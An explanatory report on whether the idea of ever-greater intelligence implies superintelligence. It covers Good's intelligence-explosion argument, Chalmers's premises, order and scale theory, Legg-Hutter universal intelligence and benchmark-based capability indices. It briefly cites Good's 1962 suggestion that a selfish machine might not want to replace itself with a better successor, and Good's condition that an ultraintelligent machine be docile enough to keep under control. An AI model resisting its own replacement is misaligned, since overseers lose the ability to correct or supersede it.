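# Whether superintelligence follows from the idea that there is always a greater intelligence

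## The argument and its premises

Superintelligence usually means an intelligence far above that of any human being, and most people who write about it have an artificial one in mind. Some arguments that it is possible, or that it will one day exist, start from a ranking. Minds differ in intelligence, so it seems that one could rank them. Humans hold some place in the ranking, and every place seems to have another above it. In this report, an ordering argument is any argument that infers something about superintelligence from the claim that intelligences can be ranked and that a given rank has others above it.

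Most later writers quote the statistician I. J. Good's version of the argument, from his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he infers that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations drop this condition, but Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* keeps it.

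By Good's definition, an ultraintelligent machine designs better than any human being, but it does not immediately follow that it can design something better than itself, as an intelligence explosion requires. David Chalmers (2010) supplies the reasoning in *The Singularity*. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is one of the machines that people are able to design. Since it is a better designer than they are, it can design something more intelligent than any of those machines, and therefore more intelligent than itself. Chalmers applies similar reasoning to each successor. However, Good's definition guarantees only that the first machine is a better designer than people are. From the second round on, the argument needs the further assumption that each new machine is a better designer than the last, or roughly that more intelligence brings more skill at design.

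Good's passage is also conditional. It describes what would happen if someone built an ultraintelligent machine. Whether anyone will build one is a separate question, on which Good made forecasts. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he guessed 1978, and three years later he thought it more probable than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, which counts against his forecasts but doesn't affect the conditional claim.

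In 1962, Good imagined machines rising through a ranking of intelligence. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby. A small percentage added to the cost would bring them to the baby Newton and beyond. They would then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good considered that a "ceiling" might keep machines' work below gifted human standards, but he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. He did not claim that its absence followed from the ranking.

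James Barrat, writing for Gizmodo, calls the 1965 passage a "simple and elegant proof". Whether it is a proof depends on its validity and its soundness. An argument is valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the premises are false. For example, "all fish can fly, a trout is a fish, so a trout can fly" is valid. An argument is sound when it is valid and its premises are true, as in "all fish have gills, a trout is a fish, so a trout has gills". The assumption about design skill closes one gap between Good's premises and his conclusion, but another remains because a long run of improvements may add up to very little. A version that closed both gaps would still be sound only if the added assumptions were true, and a definition cannot make them true.

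### Three arguments with one starting point

The idea that there is always something more intelligent can lead to at least three arguments, and people who discuss superintelligence often shift between them.

In the no-top argument, the premise is that every level of intelligence, without exception, has a greater one above it, and the conclusion is that a superintelligence is possible. The room argument has the same conclusion, but its premise is only about the human level: physics allows intelligence greater than human intelligence. In the builder argument, the premise is about a process over time, in which each machine can build a better one, and the conclusion is that a superintelligence will exist.

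One can accept the builder argument and still hold that intelligence has an upper limit. John Danaher does something close to this in a blog essay, *The Singularity* (2012), where he defines the "Explosion Thesis" as the claim that every AI creates a more intelligent one "up to some limit of intelligence or resources". This process would still be an explosion if the limit were high enough. One can also accept that intelligence far above the human level is possible but deny that humans can create systems more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers calls this possibility a failure of takeoff.

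Danaher also distinguishes greater-than-human AI from an intelligence explosion, two ideas that ordering arguments tend to conflate. Someone may expect machines to become more intelligent than humans and still doubt that they will set off a runaway series of ever more intelligent machines. Danaher put the probability of greater-than-human AI at about 0.75 but declined to give a figure for the explosion, because he could not estimate the chance that intelligence and resources impose no limit.

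### Chalmers's version

Chalmers's article remains the standard careful statement of the case. He uses three terms. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human being. AI+ is artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human being. AI++, for which he also uses the word superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human being as that person is beyond a mouse. In slightly rearranged wording, Chalmers argues:

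1. Absent defeaters, AI will exist before long.
2. If AI exists, then, absent defeaters, AI+ will exist soon after.
3. If AI+ exists, then, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist soon after.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

The argument is valid. In it, "before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and "before too long" means the sum of one "before long" period and two "soon after" periods. Chalmers chose long periods because many advocates spoke of the whole sequence taking decades, and he wanted a conclusion that did not depend on their dates.

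Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who reported on a talk by Chalmers for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, took "absent defeaters" to mean the absence of anything that may get in the way. That reading makes the conclusion nearly empty, since it would mean only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. Chalmers rules this reading out in the article, where he counts as defeaters only things that stop intelligent systems from using their existing capacity to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a ban or a decision not to proceed could be a defeater. If humans lack the capacity to build AI+, that makes premise 2 false rather than counting as a defeater. Chalmers concedes that the distinction is blurry in places, since a shortage of resources could be classed as either a defeater or a lack of capacity.

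Good had already noticed one such obstacle in 1962, when he wrote that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself by designing a much better one. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

Very little in the first two premises depends on an ordering. Chalmers offers two arguments for the first. One is that the brain is a machine and people will be able to emulate it, simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too, and faster. For the second premise, he relies on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making AI that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He thinks direct programming and machine learning are extendible but brain emulation is not, because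 past a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. A person could dispute all these claims about biology and engineering while agreeing that minds form a perfect ranking with no end.

Premise 3 is where the ranking does its work. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and he writes δ for the difference in intelligence between them. One system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if it leads by at least δ. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is one that AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than its creator. The argument then has three steps:

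1. If AI+ exists, AI₁ exists, which is true by definition.
2. Whenever some AIₙ exists, then, absent defeaters, an AIₙ₊₁ will exist.
3. If the sequence continues in this way, it will reach AI++.

The conclusion follows by mathematical induction, which proves a claim for every whole number by showing that it holds for the first and that, if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. Step 2 rests on a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers considers this thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument.

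Chalmers admits that one could resist step 3 by arguing that no number of increases by δ would add up to the difference between AI+ and AI++. He responds by treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. If each generation is then 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, 49 generations are enough, since 1.1 to the power of 49 is about 107. This response presupposes a scale on which "100 times as intelligent" means something. Chalmers notes that for any measure on which the argument succeeds, there will almost certainly be a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that agree well enough with intuitive judgements of intelligence.

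The induction does not establish how quickly intelligence would increase. To support "soon after", Chalmers adds a separate premise, that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the singularity hypothesis, describes its advocates as claiming much more than that each system in a sequence surpasses the last. They claim that growth accelerates rapidly and that artificial agents quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent" than their creators.

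### The vocabulary of orders

Some terms from order theory help show where these arguments hold and where they fail. A total order ranks any two different items, as with heights, where one is always greater. A partial order can leave some pairs unranked. Suppose one person counts as more able than another only if she is better at everything. If Ana is better at chess and Ben is better at translation, neither ranks above the other.

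The greatest element of an order is above everything else in it, like the tallest person in a room when people are ordered by height. A maximal element merely has nothing above it. If people are instead ranked above those they beat at everything, and nobody in the room beats Ana or Ben at everything, then both are maximal and the room has no greatest element. Some orders have neither, such as the whole numbers, where every number has a larger one.

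A series can have no greatest member and still have a low upper bound, which is a level that no member exceeds. In the series 100, 150, 175, 187.5 and so on, each step is half the size of the one before. Every member has a greater one after it, but none exceeds 200.

An order alone also doesn't give the distances between the things it ranks. It can place a human above a mouse and a machine above the human without settling which gap is wider. Chalmers's definition of AI++ compares two gaps, so it needs more than an order. For most of his argument, he assumes a measure that assigns an intelligence value to any system.

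### The premises in full

With these terms the ordering arguments fit into one reconstruction. It has five premises and two conclusions.

1. Comparison premise: "more intelligent than" ranks minds and machines in one order.
2. No-top premise: for every level of intelligence there is a greater one.
3. Room premise: levels far above the human one are physically possible.
4. Builder premise: human beings can build a machine more intelligent than themselves, and it and each successor can build a better one.
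5. Size premise: the successive improvements add up to a very large one.
6. First conclusion: a superintelligence is possible.
7. Second conclusion: absent defeaters, a superintelligence will exist.

The three arguments draw on different parts of the list.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No-top argument | Comparison, no-top | A superintelligence is possible |
| Room argument | Comparison, room | A superintelligence is possible |
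| Builder argument | Comparison, builder, size | A superintelligence will exist, absent defeaters |

All three versions use the premise that intelligence can be compared between systems. Chalmers acknowledges that his own does, saying that the notions of AI+ and AI++ make no sense unless such comparisons are possible.

The no-top argument is invalid as it stands. Every level of intelligence could have a greater one without any being far above the human level, because the levels might approach a bound not far above it, like the series that never passes 200. The phrase "there is" is also ambiguous. A level of intelligence may exist as a position in an order, as a very large number does, even if no physical system could ever reach it. To repair the argument, one would have to add that the levels rise far beyond the human one and that physics permits something to reach them. Together, these additions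 amount to the room premise, which makes the no-top premise unnecessary.

The room argument is valid, but its conclusion adds almost nothing to its premise. Superintelligence means a level of intelligence far above the human one, so anyone who accepts that such levels are physically possible has already accepted that superintelligence is possible. The argument therefore depends on the evidence for its premise. Showing only that humans are not at the top would not be enough, because the highest possible level could be only slightly above the human one.

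The builder argument does not use the no-top premise either. Chalmers points out that the induction need not continue forever. The argument needs only that each system can build a better one for a limited number of generations, perhaps a hundred, if that many steps reach superintelligence. It also does not need the room premise as a separate assumption, because a series of machines that reaches far above the human level shows that there was room for it. So if physics left little room above human beings, the builder premise and the size premise could not both be true.

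The claim that there is always a greater intelligence gives these arguments much of their appeal, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for either conclusion.

Even in their best form, the no-top and room arguments show only that superintelligence is possible, not that it will exist. A staircase of a million steps is also possible, but nobody has built one. The builder argument goes further by adding agents who can build superintelligence, but its central premise is still only about what they can do. Chalmers gets from "can" to "will" by assuming that anyone with a capacity will exercise it if they are sufficiently motivated and circumstances are reasonably favourable. The defeaters clause covers cases where the motive or the circumstances are missing. He takes these cases seriously, and thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational ones, in which people or their machines could take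 the next step but do not.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang in 2021 compared reasoning of this kind to Anselm's proof of God's existence. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) classed believers in the singularity as fideists, people who hold a doctrine on faith. If the comparison with Anselm is fair, the argument tries to derive a fact about the world from a ranking of ideas. Testing that charge requires finding the faulty step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* reports that Bertrand Russell thought it much easier to become convinced that such proofs fail than to find where they go wrong.

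## Whether "more intelligent than" puts minds in a single order

The comparison premise, that "more intelligent than" ranks minds and machines in one order, is the only premise that all three ordering arguments share.

### Dominance and weights

If a machine is at least as good as a person at every task and better at one or more, it is hard to dispute that the machine is more able. This relation is usually called dominance. Suppose an examiner scores three agents from 0 to 10 on three tasks.

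| Agent | Proving theorems | Translation | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 5 |

A dominates C because it matches C at translation and beats it at the other two tasks. B also dominates C. But A is better at proving theorems and B is better at translation, so neither dominates the other. Dominance therefore gives only a partial order.

To rank A against B, one has to decide how much skill at one task makes up for a lack of it at another. The simplest way is to weight each task and add up the weighted scores. With equal weights, B beats A by 19 to 18. If proving theorems counts double, A beats B by 27 to 24. C comes last both times, and would under any positive weights, because both other agents dominate it. In general, one agent ranks above another under all positive weights exactly when it dominates the other.

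Other rules involve the same kind of decision. Ranking agents by their weakest task, for example, would put B first by treating A's skill at theorems as irrelevant. The marking scheme also matters, because scoring translation out of 20 instead of 10 effectively doubles its weight.

### The case against one scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that intelligence is not a single dimension, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a "meaningless concept". He attributes much of the belief in superhuman AI to a picture of intelligence as a single line, like loudness in decibels. He finds this picture in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where the line rises from a small animal to a genius, so it is easy to imagine the line continuing past the genius. A commentary in The New Atlantis similarly argues that asking whether a dog, a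 crow or a chimp is more intelligent isn't really meaningful, because each has the abilities that suit its way of life.

Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise. The agents in the table differ along three dimensions, yet it is meaningful and true to say that A is more able than C. Similarly, a machine could be better than humans at some tasks and worse at none, however many dimensions intelligence has. If it has more than one, we can't assume that every pair of minds can be ranked, but some pairs may be.

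The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue more carefully that one can construct a scale of general intelligence, but that any such scale is arbitrary. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. To turn it into a number, someone would have to list the types of task, weight them, score a system on each and combine the results, perhaps with a rule that severe incompetence at an important task lowers the total. "Model X" might give a system a score of 3.56, but there would always be a "Model Y", about as plausible, that gave a very different score.

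Choosing which tasks to count is as much of a problem as weighting them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that humans can't detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and that almost all human plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. A test of tasks that people do well therefore favours people. They don't think IQ tests solve the problem either. Language models can score above the human average on these tests, but the scores at best correlate with wider abilities in humans, which is no reason to expect the same correlation in machines.

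How much the weights given to different tasks affect a ranking of intelligence depends on how closely abilities at those tasks correlate. If every agent that was better at one task was also better at the others, all weightings would give the same ranking. According to Chalmers, many researchers accept a general intelligence, often labelled *g*, that correlates with many human cognitive capacities, while others think it is a statistical artefact. Even if *g* is real in humans, it may not extend to artificial systems. Researchers have to measure whether these systems' abilities rise together closely enough to justify a single score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

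Several commentators on Chalmers's article, including the philosopher Jesse Prinz, also questioned the concept of general intelligence. Prinz's reply, *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, opens with a different complaint, that the argument "proves both too much and too little". It would prove too much because, if it were right, a singularity would already exist. When Chalmers answered his critics in 2012, he discussed Prinz's suggestions that humans may be living in a simulation and that a catastrophe may come before a singularity, but not Prinz's doubts about general intelligence. Chalmers's original article answers such doubts with a version of the argument that doesn't use the concept.

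### A measure that ranks every agent

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) avoids an arbitrary list of tasks by including every task and weighting them by a general principle. Its formula is based on the informal idea that intelligence is an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Almost any game or test fits this pattern. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and it receives a reward if it is right. The total reward from any environment can never exceed 1. An agent's universal intelligence is then

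Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could in principle simulate. Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is the total reward that it can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the complexity of that environment. In words, universal intelligence is an agent's expected reward added up over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more.

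Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given string on a chosen computer. Legg and Hutter call this computer the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Each environment has a string that describes it, and each extra bit of that string's complexity halves the environment's weight. An environment of complexity 13 counts for an eighth as much as one of complexity 10.

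Legg and Hutter favour simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They illustrate it with a typical intelligence test question, which asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10. A polynomial also fits all four numbers and gives 58, but test setters count 10 as correct because its rule is simpler. Agents that reason this way do better on average when the weights are based on simplicity.

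The measure gives each agent a single number, so any two agents either tie or one scores higher. Legg and Hutter value being able to compare agents directly "on a single scale". They rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very simple program that records which actions earned rewards and usually repeats the best one. Deep Blue excels in one fairly complex environment, which has little weight in the measure, while the simple program can exploit regularities in a great many environments.

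Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Hutter instead compare their simple agents by argument, which they say is usually difficult with more complex ones. They don't know where humans would rank. Much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, so they say people might not score very high compared with some machine-learning algorithms. A measure that ranks every agent may therefore not put them in the familiar order from mice through humans to machines, but Chalmers needs a measure that agrees with intuitive judgements.

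AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest score. At each step, it considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed so far, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. In effect, it maximises the same weighted sum that the measure calculates, so no agent can outscore it. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect the equations for AIXI. Its top score therefore follows from how they built the scale, and is not evidence that anything like AIXI could exist. AIXI itself is uncomputable, which means that no computer could run it.

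### The choice of reference machine

The weights depend on the reference machine, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. Switching machines changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed number of bits, but each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of 20 bits can change the weight by a factor of about a million. In 2007, Legg and Hutter conceded that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

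Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. Suppose that AIXI, built on an ordinary reference machine, begins with a certain action. One can design an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever after that action and 1 forever after any other first action. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. On that machine, the original AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that begins differently scores at least 0.999.

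The method can also raise an agent's score. For any agent that a computer could run, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as possible. That machine gives most of the weight to an environment that forever punishes any departure from what that agent would do. Even an agent that does nothing can score near the top this way. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

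A defender of the measure could reply that nobody would choose such machines. Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but point out that there is no accepted account of which machines are natural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find one by looking at how easily machines can simulate each other, but he found that the stable ranking he was looking for doesn't exist. One could instead require acceptable machines to be easy to simulate on a standard machine, but somebody would still have to choose the standard.

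These results show that simplicity alone doesn't determine a ranking. Someone has to choose a reference machine, just as someone had to choose the weights for A and B. But the results concern the worst case, and don't show that ordinary reference machines disagree about ordinary agents. Legg and Hutter found that the order of their own simple examples was not very sensitive to which machine they chose.

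Using dominance instead of weights doesn't give a single order either. Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other when the tasks include every computable environment, so even AIXI doesn't dominate an agent that does nothing. If two agents act differently at some point, one environment can bring both to that point, then reward the first forever and give the second nothing. Another environment can do the reverse, so each agent does better than the other in some environment.

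Across all computable environments, no mind dominates another. Weighting the environments makes it possible to rank every mind, but the order depends on the choice of reference machine. A defender of the comparison premise therefore has to work with a narrower set of tasks.

### Dominance on the tasks that matter

Narrowing the set of tasks can settle comparisons without any weights. In the table, A and B are unranked, but A dominates B if only proving theorems and driving matter. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, narrows the tasks in this way. It requires an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The words "of interest" exclude environments designed to penalize good reasoning, and the definition needs no overall score. Because it only compares one machine with human beings,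 it also doesn't require a total order that would rank dogs against crows.

The restriction makes the comparison relative to human concerns. Daniel Dennett objected to Chalmers that any measure of intelligence humans devised would be so human-centred that it would distort what it was meant to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so a conclusion based on it would still be very significant. This is a good reply for his purposes, because a machine that far surpassed people at science, strategy and engineering would matter to us even if it couldn't sense electrical fields. But the conclusion now concerns a chosen list of abilities, and a different list could give a different result.

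Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that machines will meet Bostrom's standard of being "better than humans in virtually all domains". They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman abilities with failures that few humans would share. They think people will probably keep some advantages as long as human and machine architectures differ. This is a forecast about what machines will be able to do, and it could be wrong. In making it, they accept that the standard has a meaning, which is enough for Bostrom's comparison.

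The words "virtually all" cause a problem in the builder argument, which compares machines across many generations. If each machine dominates its maker, the last one dominates the first, but being better at most tasks doesn't carry over in this way. Suppose a machine scores 1, 2 and 3 on three tasks. It builds a machine that scores 2, 3 and 1, which builds one that scores 3, 1 and 2, which builds one that scores 1, 2 and 3. Each machine is better than its maker at two of the three tasks, yet the fourth has the same scores as the first. With a hundred tasks, every machine could beat its maker at 99 of them and the series could still return to its starting scores. Nobody expects real machines to follow this pattern, but it shows that the builder argument needs either dominance at every step or one measure that stays fixed throughout.

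### Chalmers's version without general intelligence

Chalmers takes the second option. He replaces intelligence with any specific capacity G that one can compare between systems and that amplifies itself, meaning that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. Programming ability might be an example. He must also assume that humans can create a system with more G than they have, and that a large enough increase in G will produce any given level of some capacity H that people care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning.

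The argument is then much the same as before. G′ is the highest level of G that a system can create. Suppose that G is programming ability, that humans have a G of 100, and that they can build a machine with a G of 110, which makes their G′ 110. The machine's G is 10 per cent higher than theirs, so its G′ must also be at least 10 per cent higher, which is at least 121. The machine it builds can then build one with a G of at least 133.1. If a superhuman level of H requires a thousand times the human level of G, 73 such steps are enough.

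This version requires only a ranking of systems by one capacity, which is much easier to defend than a single order of all minds. Some difficulty remains, because programming is itself a collection of tasks and two programmers may have different strengths. But a narrower capacity leaves less room for such conflicts, and people may find it easier to agree on how to weight the tasks.

This conclusion is narrower, because an explosion in programming ability is not necessarily an explosion in the ability to do science, wage war or make peace. Chalmers accepts that each of these links is a substantive question, and that capacities which correlate in humans may not correlate in artificial systems. But he argues that the correlation has to hold only within some type of system that people can build, not across all possible minds. He adds that G doesn't have to bring H with it directly, provided that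 it brings the ability to create systems with H. A brilliant designer, for instance, could design happy systems without being happy. These points make the links easier to establish, but do not show that they hold. The original version of the argument used "intelligence" for both the capacity that grows and the capacities that people care about, which made it easy to overlook that a link was needed.

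### Order and distance

Even a perfect ranking of minds would not supply everything the ordering arguments use. A ranking is an ordinal scale, which records only which of two things is greater. An interval scale also lets us compare differences. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Statements such as "twice as much" need a ratio scale, like length, which has a true zero.

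Chalmers's definition of superintelligence compares a machine's lead over humans with the human lead over a mouse, so it needs at least an interval scale. The following three sets of scores all put a mouse, a human and a machine in the same order.

| Scale | Mouse | Human | Machine | Human's lead over mouse | Machine's lead over human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 9 | 90 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
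| 3 | 0 | 100 | 101 | 100 | 1 |

The machine far exceeds the threshold for superintelligence on the first scale, barely meets it on the second, and falls far short on the third. The order alone gives no reason to prefer one scale over another. Pigliucci, in his report for IEET, wrote that one would need a quantitative measure of intelligence to tell AI from AI+ or AI++. He is right about AI++, but an order is enough for AI+, which only has to be more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

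The size premise, that the successive improvements add up to a very large one, has the same problem. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers that a series of ever smaller increases approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions require every increase to be at least a fixed amount, δ. Both assume that the increases have sizes. On an ordinal scale they have none, so one could relabel the shrinking series 100, 150, 175, 187.5 as 1, 2, 3, 4 without changing the order. A ranking therefore can't show whether a series of improvements is levelling off.

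Claims about rapid growth require even more than a single order. Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* treats acceleration as part of that hypothesis. Growth accelerates when later increases are larger than earlier ones over the same length of time, which makes sense only if one can compare the sizes of increases. Claims that one mind is "10 per cent more intelligent" than another, or "100 times as intelligent", require a ratio scale.

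IQ scores don't put all minds in a single order. As Legg and Hutter explain, IQ began as the ratio of mental age to actual age, so a child of 10 who performed like a normal 12-year-old had an IQ of 120. Psychologists have since abandoned mental age, and a modern IQ score gives a person's position relative to a group, on a scale adjusted to have an average of 100. Somebody with an IQ of 150 is far above average, but not 50 per cent more intelligent than somebody with an IQ of 100.

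Legg-Hutter scores are averages of reward, but they fit poorly with the usual claims that one mind is many times as intelligent as another. In the version that Leike and Hutter use, every score lies between 0 and 1, and they consider it natural to choose weights that give an agent acting at random a score of one half. On that scale, no possible agent, including AIXI, is twice as intelligent as one that acts at random. Stretching the scale could allow larger ratios, but they would depend on how one chose to stretch it.

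Speed does have a ratio scale, so "millions of times faster" has a clear meaning. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, or about 158 million seconds. He suggests that such a being would come very close to superintelligence even if its methods of reasoning were hardly better than human ones. In his original article, however, he had assumed that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence.

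## What measurements of AI systems show about a single scale

Researchers mostly use benchmarks to test whether the abilities of AI systems rise together. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, the comparison premise is roughly true of the models tested.

### One number for each model

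Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This is difficult mainly because many models have not been tested on the same benchmarks. Old benchmarks are too easy to separate new models, and old models score close to zero on hard new ones. Epoch therefore estimates how hard each benchmark is from the scores of models tested on several of them. If the same models score about 80 per cent on one benchmark and 20 per cent on another, the second is harder. The index can then compare a model tested only on the first with a model tested only on the second.

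Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope that sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 per cent, and one two units above scores 88 per cent. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, just under a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

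The formula gives each model one value of C, so it would rank the models even if their abilities were unrelated. The existence of such an index is therefore not evidence for a single order. Ho and colleagues write that one number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do, and that they chose one for simplicity. The evidence is how well the formula fits the scores. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, its predictions accounted on average for about 71 per cent of the variation in the real scores, and on those with more than 40, for about 81 per cent.

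The benchmark scores do not determine the zero of the scale or the size of its unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It describes the scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. That would make ECI an interval scale, like Celsius.

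But the equal intervals come from the formula. Suppose one replaces every capability C with K = e^C and every difficulty D with L = e^D. The formula becomes

score = K^α / (K^α + L^α),

which predicts exactly the same scores. In the units that Ho and colleagues use, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which is 1.7 times as much. On the new scale GPT-5 has 2.9 times as much as GPT-4, and on Epoch's published scale it has about 1.2 times as much. All three scales put GPT-5 above GPT-4, and no benchmark result could show which ratio is right. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a similar point by comparing ECI with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same gain as going from 115 to 130. ECI can therefore help with the comparison premise, but it cannot supply the distances that the size premise needs.

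### How much one factor explains

Researchers often use principal component analysis to find out how much of the variation in models' test scores a single number can capture. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. If scores on all the tests were perfectly correlated, the first sum, or component, would explain all the variation. Factor analysis is a closely related method.

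Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component of the data behind ECI captures about half the variation. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a larger share using only five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran a factor analysis on many more models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports the largest share, but only for cybersecurity tasks.

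| Source | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | 95% |

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) covers 133 benchmarks, more than any of these, and 84 models. Its analysis predicted missing scores best with two components. The first weights all 133 benchmarks in the same direction, and the second separates domains. The method had filled in many missing scores, but in a check that used only the reported scores, 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlated positively with the first component.

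In earlier work from 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they identified with reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić found one. The *ADELE technical blog* treats this conflict as a sign that the benchmarks did not meet the conditions for factor analysis, one of which is that the tests cover most of the relevant abilities. The same doubt applies to the newer results, because five similar tests will produce a strong common factor regardless of the models' other abilities.

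According to Krakauer, the first component typically explains 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in human test scores, so language models can look more one-dimensional than people. However, the range of models tested affects the result. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, height and vocabulary would correlate strongly because older children are taller and know more words. Similarly, newer models beat older ones at almost everything. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. To correct for this, Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so most of the common factor remained.

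Model size may also explain the dominant factor in benchmark data. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that this factor appears to be a proxy for scale, because larger models do better on most tests. If so, the factor would partly measure the resources a developer put into a model. It could still rank the models correctly, but would be weaker evidence that they share one underlying ability.

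Epoch AI also found a second, smaller component, of borderline statistical significance. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and weaker at vision and mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that the advantage in software has lasted through most generations of Claude. The gap in mathematics may be narrowing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within a point of their general ECI.

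### Large gaps and close pairs

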